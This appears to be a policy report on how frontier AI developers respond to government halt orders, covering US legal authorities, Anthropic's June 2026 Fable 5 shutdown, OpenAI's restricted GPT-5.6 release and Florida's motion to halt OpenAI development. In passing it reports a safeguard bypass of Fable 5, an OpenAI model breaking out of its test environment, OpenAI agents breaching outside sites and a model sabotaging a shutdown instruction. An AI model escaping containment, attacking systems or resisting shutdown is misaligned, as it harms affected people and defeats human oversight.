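# Whether AI developers would comply with, contest or evade a government halt order

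## What a halt order is and how a developer can respond

A halt order is a binding instruction from a government or a court to stop training, using or releasing an AI model. In the United States, several officials could try to issue one, each under a different law, and a company's duties and ability to resist would depend on who issued it. The companies in question are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

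A training run is the computation that produces a model. For weeks or months, large numbers of chips process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. There is no agreed size at which a run becomes a frontier run. Lawmakers tend to measure size by the amount of computation, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other substantial modification as well as the original run, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

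### What an order could stop

An order could forbid training, internal use or release, and a ban on one need not affect the others. Release means giving outsiders access through an app, a paid programming interface or published weights. Anyone can check whether a hosted model has gone offline. Internal use means the developer's own staff run the model, for instance to write code or help build its successor, and outsiders may never hear of it. Training is also hard to see from outside, but it is fairly easy to interrupt without permanent loss because developers save copies of the weights during a run and can resume from the last copy. During a pause, their chips sit idle and they lose ground to rivals.

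The best-known American order so far came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5. The lawyer Charlie Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that this amounted in practice to a mandate to withdraw the model from the public.

### The forms an order could take

| Form | Who issues it | When disobedience becomes punishable |
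|---|---|---|
| Court injunction | A judge, usually at the request of a government or a private party | Disobedience is contempt at once, but a court must find the contempt before it imposes a sanction |
| Agency order under a statute | The department or agency that Congress named | It depends on the statute: sometimes at once, sometimes only after a court has ordered compliance |
| Export licence requirement | The Commerce Department | At once; a wilful breach is a federal crime |
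| Emergency presidential order | The president, usually acting through a department | At once if the order rests on a statute with penalties; otherwise only after a court has ordered compliance |
| Informal request | Any official | Never, by itself |

A company deciding whether to fight an order has to consider when it could be penalized for not complying. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce its orders, so an employer can hold out until the court does so and lose little by waiting. By contrast, a company that ignores an export rule while challenging it in court risks prosecution for any violations in the meantime.

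LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from a legal research institute, explains that export rules count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can also impose some licence requirements on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without public rulemaking. These powers don't forbid an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. But a rule that kept foreign engineers away from the weights could badly slow a training run, and it would also limit the company's internal use of the model.

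An informal request can come in an executive order. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Allison Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call described as setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the programme, which tests models for offensive hacking ability before release. Developers can legally decline to take part. But ten days later the same administration issued its export order on Fable 5, so a developer could reasonably question how voluntary the next request would be.

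### Emergency powers already in law

Could a president stop a training run without new legislation? The usual candidates are two older statutes.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president power over private industry for "national defense", a term whose definition Congress has widened several times. Under its first title, the president can make companies put certain contracts ahead of others and can allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI describes two ways the government could use these powers to restrict AI development. It could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet licensing conditions, or it could order developers that fail those conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the title and thinks it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the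 Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the contract power to get more masks and ventilators made.

A closer precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Act's information-gathering power to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Critics objected even to this, arguing that the statute is about production, not restriction. A LawAI analysis called the objection legally dubious. It looks stronger against an order to stop training, because the government would be using a production statute to prevent production. The 2019 renewal of the Act also ran only to September 2025, so an order issued now would need a later renewal.

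The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Under it, the president can declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. LawAI lists the statute among the more promising existing authorities for AI oversight. It would suit a ban on renting an American model to foreign customers, but it is a much poorer fit for a domestic company training on domestic chips. The government might point to foreign shareholders or customers to establish the foreign interest, but it would still need a foreign threat, and the developer could argue that the danger, if there is one, comes from its own data centre. Wilful violation of an order under either statute is a crime, so even a developer confident of winning this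 argument would be taking a risk if it continued training in the meantime.

LawAI's short answer to whether existing law could support full oversight of frontier AI is "no". A bill in the previous U.S. Congress recorded similar testimony from September 2023 that the government may lack the authority to respond to extreme risks from frontier models.

### Stopping powers proposed in Congress in 2026

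Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated *The Great American AI Act* (2026) in June as a discussion draft. It would require large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. A verifier who concluded that a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have seven days to refer the matter to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. The attorneys general could then sue for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

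Readers disagree about how far that injunction would go. Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop the verifier model, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that an attorney general could ask a court to block deployment of a model that a verifier found too dangerous. Bullock doubts that the draft makes clear what happens if a developer's precautions turn out to be inadequate. The text better supports Bullock, because the injunction is for "ensuring compliance with the provisions of this section", and the verification section mostly requires developers to hire a verifier, open their records to inspection and file reports. Hadfield's reading has some support in the neighbouring section, which would require a developer to follow its own published safety framework, including its procedure for deciding whether to deploy. A court could enforce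 that requirement, but neither section gives any official the power to suspend a model.

The FRONTIER Act does include that power. Its sponsors drew it from the larger draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026) and introduced it on July 23. Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

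The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would take effect when served and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided there was no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and rule within 30 days of the request. While the provisional order was in effect, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it, so a developer could lose six weeks of training before any judge looked at the facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but suing would not by itself pause the order.

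Violations would cost up to $10 million each, with each day counted as a separate violation, and a wilful violator could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill's text has two weak points. First, it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer early in a run might argue that there is no frontier model yet for the order to name. The government would answer that the bill covers "development" and counts anyone who has begun such training as a frontier developer. The government would probably win this argument, but the drafters could have prevented it with clearer wording. The second weak point is proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, points out that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist.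 A Secretary who had to write down the factual basis for a finding would face the same problem.

The bill would also take powers away from the federal government. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes section 8 as the exclusive means by which any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill text expressly includes the president. An order issued on those grounds under export law or the Defense Production Act would be unenforceable. An order issued for another reason, such as keeping a model from foreign rivals, would presumably survive. The clause binds only federal officials, so it would not by itself prevent a state from seeking a halt in court, as Florida has already done with a motion to stop OpenAI's development.

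Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival measure on the same day, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only after an incident such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing ten deaths. The bill lists stopping a model from running, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not halting training. It covers only companies that already sell access to their models. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

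None of these proposals was law by mid-September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. In July, a week after an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on a federal framework. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, responded to the incident by seeking a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

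### How a developer can respond

A developer complies fully if it stops what the order names on time and does not contest the order. A developer that complies under protest also stops, but disputes the order in public, in negotiation or in court. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, withdrawing the model while denying that the flagged technique was dangerous. A government that only wants the run stopped has little reason to care which kind of compliance it gets, at least until a judge suspends the order.

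Conditional compliance means being willing to stop only if the government makes rivals stop too. Before any order exists, this is a policy position, and perhaps a sensible one. But once a binding order names a single developer, that developer is disobeying if it keeps training until its competitors stop. The Defense Production Act offers a lawful way for developers to stop together. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits, and LawAI mentions agreements to pause or pace training runs as a possible use of this power.

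Evasion means continuing the forbidden activity by concealing it, relocating it or reading the order in a way that defeats its purpose. The third kind can be hard to distinguish from good-faith interpretation, because lawyers also read orders narrowly for honest reasons. For example, a developer ordered to stop work on one model might start a "new" model from that model's saved weights. Unless it provided otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the named model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, and it would bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly joins in. Section 8 of the Act includes no inspection power, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to verify a shutdown through audits, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

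Open refusal means the developer continues the work it was ordered to halt and admits doing so, most likely claiming that the order is unlawful. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusal would be a poor way to set up a test case, because a company could not contest the validity of a final order in the penalty suit and would have to bring its own challenge.

### What the evidence can show

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a government ordering a frontier training run stopped. The Fable 5 order dealt with access, and Florida's motion is a request to a judge. Any forecast of how a developer would behave therefore rests on indirect evidence.

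The conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI under government pressure in 2026 is evidence about the companies in question, but a company that gives way over customers' access to a finished model might still fight to develop its next one. Oil drillers, wind farm builders and steel companies have faced real orders to stop work or hand over their plants, with large sums at stake. Their cases are better evidence on whether big firms obey than on whether they cheat, because an inspector can see a drilling rig but cannot easily see what a data centre is computing. The law of contempt and compensation determines the penalties for disobeying and what a company may receive for obeying. This affects the company's incentives but is only a loose guide to what its executives would do in the first week. Statements by executives, employees and investors are the weakest evidence, since nobody has yet had to give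 anything up to stand by them, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a developer would stop while its rivals kept training.

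## The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's newest models offline

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has received a binding U.S. order that cut users off from a model. It complied in under five hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong, then negotiated its release from the order over the next two and a half weeks.

### The release and Amazon's report

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set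 them to block a good deal of harmless work too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

Anthropic had told officials several times that the release was coming and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But relations were already bad. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that after the administration approved a list of 111 Mythos users, Anthropic added about 50 organisations to it, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told them that the company quickly cut off a telecoms customer when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

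Then researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the issue with White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every frontier model, not just Fable 5, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

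Administration officials believed that the bypass opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models and found that all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the research. The public evidence on the bypass's severity favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic and the government has not published its own assessment.

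### Whether Anthropic refused a request first

Officials say that before issuing the order, they spent hours on Friday, June 12, urging Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) recounts that, according to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and the administration then reluctantly imposed controls. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

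A source close to Anthropic disputes the administration's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source says the first call gave no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and denies that Anthropic ever refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether the company said that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat.

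These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic may have declined to take the model down immediately without ever refusing to fix the bypass. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to withdraw anything. That would fit both accounts, though the article is a summary of press reports and not a strong source. Either way, officials asked for a withdrawal, and Fable 5 was still running when their letter arrived. Anthropic complied with much the same demand that evening, once it had legal force.

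### How a rule about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

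The order's wording did not bar Americans from using the model. Anthropic switched it off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that people also reach a model through internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that calls it automatically. A request from an American company's account could therefore come from a foreign employee whom Anthropic could not identify.

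A less cautious developer might have tried a partial shutdown, such as keeping the model up for customers who declared that all their users were American, but that would not have pleased Lutnick. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. So Anthropic did not do more than the government wanted when it took the models offline for everyone, even though the order formally covered only foreigners.

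Anthropic complied under protest. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company disputed that a narrow bypass justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. It also called the affair a misunderstanding, which left room for a deal.

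### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On the evening of June 18, Herrera and Nolan reported that both models were still offline, although Politico had written that a deal was being worked out. Some websites wrongly say the models returned that day. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency disagreed and made it do more.

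Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26, the same day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who got it.

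Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, and Anthropic continued negotiating with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

### The legal theory

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, and applying them to a chatbot took several steps.

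The government needed an export to regulate. Exports include sending an item abroad and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The second kind, called a "deemed export", is how the order could reach foreign engineers at Anthropic's American offices.

The order also needed a licence requirement that covered these two models. A Biden-era rule would have put some model weights on the published control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. An "is informed" letter can impose a licence requirement on an item that isn't listed. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

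BIS can send one of these letters only on certain legal grounds. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence end use, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the intelligence concern some basis in fact, but describes a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds as unprecedented. A rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia doesn't seem to justify cutting off Canadian programmers.

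The weakest step was treating remote use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that the cloud industry has relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

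One possible answer for the government is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like transferring technology. Anthropic has often complained that foreign labs do this, so it would have been awkward for the company to play down the risk in court.

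Alternatively, a model's individual outputs might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use something like a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein (2026) raised this possibility in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. But he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", which seems about right as it applies to ordinary customers.

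The government has a much better case on model weights. An employee with direct access to them has the technology itself, and according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, export law fits that situation fairly well. The restriction on foreign researchers inside Anthropic was therefore probably the soundest part of the order, and it is also the part a government could most easily reuse against a training run.

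### Penalties and the limits on judicial review

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a wilful violation of an export order carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Some convictions also bring forfeiture of the proceeds. The same section forbids any transaction or other action meant to evade an order, so a workaround could carry as much legal risk as open refusal.

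Commerce can also punish a company without a criminal trial. BIS's *Penalties* page lists a maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The department can bar a violator from exporting as well. It must offer a hearing before imposing these civil penalties, but it can issue a temporary order to prevent an imminent violation.

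A $1 million fine would matter little to Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $965 billion. Prison for its executives would be far more serious, as would an export ban, because the company sells to customers around the world.

Anthropic would have had difficulty challenging the order in court. People who challenge a federal agency normally use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn arbitrary decisions, but the U.S. Code exempts export control functions from the Act's judicial review provisions. A company can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their legal powers or violated the Constitution, as Lawfare explained in an analysis of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could have argued that remote access isn't an export, or that the order violated the First Amendment. Its main complaint, that Lutnick had overreacted to a minor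 bypass, would have been much harder to bring before a judge.

Lutnick did not need other departments to agree either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also denied that the order was based on a phone call, saying it was based on the government's evaluation of the model's risks.

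### Why Anthropic negotiated and a customer sued

Anthropic never sued over this order. HSF Kramer's law firm note *License to model* (2026) says the company chose to cooperate rather than bring a challenge. The company was willing to litigate, since it was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's measures against it, and in August it won a ruling reported in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

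The most likely reason Anthropic negotiated instead of suing is that negotiating was faster. Filing a lawsuit would not have suspended the order, so Anthropic would have had to keep the models offline while it waited for a judge to rule. Meanwhile, its engineers could work on the problem officials had raised. The company had also filed confidentially for a public share offering, and a long fight over whether it could sell its best product would have looked bad to investors. Even if it had won, it would have had to deal with the same officials over its next model. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House."

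Anthropic may also have complied partly on principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Anthropic repeated the idea in its June 12 statement, adding that the law should set out a fair and transparent process for using such a power. After asking for the government to have this power, the company would have looked foolish defying Lutnick's order, however badly it thought he had used his authority.

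Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued on June 23. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order clearly applied to it. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. According to the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". Anthropic stayed out of the case. When asked about it, Anthropic pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

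Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. The case therefore ended without a ruling on the government's legal theory, and the government can use that theory again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process.

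### What Anthropic conceded

In its June 30 post, Anthropic still maintained that Amazon's technique had exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos. But it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and it accepted that this would interrupt routine coding and debugging more often.

Anthropic's promises about future conduct may matter more. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments in Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose restrictions if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

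For its part, Anthropic promised that before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

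It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic agreed to because of the order. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it described the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. But reducing its cooperation would now mean breaking a promise that an official had tied to its right to sell a model, which was not the case before June 12.

### A release order is not a training halt

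Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to stop training anything, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models. Anthropic could also plausibly get Fable 5 back online by building a better filter. A developer ordered to stop a training run because the finished model might be dangerous may have nothing comparable to fix. Anthropic's willingness to wait less than three weeks for two finished models is weak evidence that it would accept a six-month halt in training.

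Anthropic may not be typical of AI developers, because its chief executive had just called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. A developer that opposed such a power might have challenged the order in court immediately, though it would have faced the same penalties if it kept its model running.

Customers could see that Fable 5 was offline. But the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and there is no public evidence of how well the company complied with that part.

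## Release limits by request, and Florida's motion to stop OpenAI's development

Federal officials also pressured developers in 2026 without issuing binding orders, and the developers mostly gave in. They resisted the states more. OpenAI tried to move a Florida lawsuit out of state court, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a court to block a California disclosure law.

### Wider access to Mythos Preview

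In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5, but kept it from the public because hackers could misuse it. About 50 organisations had access through Project Glasswing, including the National Security Agency and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 companies. The Wall Street Journal reported on April 29 that the White House opposed the plan, and an administration official confirmed the opposition that night, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

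The two reasons were security and computing capacity. David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and they presumably feared that new customers would slow the model down for government users.

No known order barred Anthropic from adding the companies anyway. Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It had a reason to avoid another quarrel with the White House. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the two sides had only just begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software.

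It is hard to tell how far Anthropic held back. The Washington Post described an approved list of 111 users, close to the 120 or so that Anthropic had wanted, so the two sides probably bargained. If officials had not agreed to the organisations that Anthropic added afterwards, the company departed from an informal understanding, which it never did with Lutnick's order.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

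In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

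OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, so it expected some government involvement. It thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic letter twelve days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

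Altman told staff about the plan the next day in a memo that The Information reported. In a passage Cybersecurity Dive quoted, he wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. He called this "not our preferred long term model" and said OpenAI hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a couple of weeks later.

The preview began on June 26 and covered all three versions of the model, including the two cheaper ones. OpenAI objected in the launch announcement, writing that this sort of government process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It also played down the danger, saying that Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's own safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings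 of an exploit but did not produce a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. The White House maintained that the company had not needed permission.

That was legally correct, because the June 2 executive order set up only voluntary reviews. OpenAI also called its limits voluntary, and told reporters that it shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback. In his memo, Altman described something closer to a government veto. OpenAI had also just seen Lutnick take a rival's best model offline in one evening.

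OpenAI said it was accepting the limits because they were "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It seems to have expected that refusing would delay the release more than agreeing would. It did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied. Fear of an order can't fully explain the decision, because OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic received its letter. OpenAI may also have wanted some of the extra time for testing. It had spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own safeguards, and planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the wider launch.

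Critics objected to how officials were using requests. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was building a "backdoor licensing regime" out of older legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules. Both criticisms matter for compliance because a developer has very little to challenge in court when it receives only a request. A developer that agrees has no order to contest, and one that refuses may get an order that takes effect before a judge can review it.

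### OpenAI's attempt to leave Florida's courts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1 in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

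OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which a defendant can do when a lawsuit depends on federal law. It pointed out that Florida had accused it of violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute that restricts collecting data from children under 13. In a July 10 motion, Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned the federal statute as one example of an unfair practice. It asked the court to make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida also called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

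Florida won the return of its suit to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, September 10, 2026) reported that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also declined to apply complete preemption, the doctrine that a federal statute can displace state law so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one.

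The detour through federal court took at least two months. Companies often prefer federal courts for reasons other than delay, so Florida's accusation may be unfair. But a developer facing a state's request for a halt could delay the first hearing the same way, even with a weak argument for moving the case. This would work less well in an emergency, since a federal judge can also issue a temporary order while deciding which court should hear the case. Florida had not yet asked for a temporary order.

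### The motion to halt development

Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, less than three weeks after the case's return to state court was reported. "Temporary injunction" is Florida's name for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until the case is decided.

Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. OpenAI could in principle end this conditional halt by getting the approval. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists further demands about ChatGPT itself. The state wants OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop collecting young children's data without parental consent, and stop misstating how safe and accurate the product is. It also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person.

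Most of Florida's evidence for halting development concerns the actions of OpenAI's own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Florida cites their breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of U.S. government websites, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

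The legal basis for a halt is public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the public at large. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The state relies heavily on this claim because its consumer protection claims don't naturally support a ban on training. If OpenAI has misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop misleading them. The training also presumably happens mostly outside Florida, so a county judge may hesitate to control it. The court could easily grant some of the demands about children and refuse to halt development.

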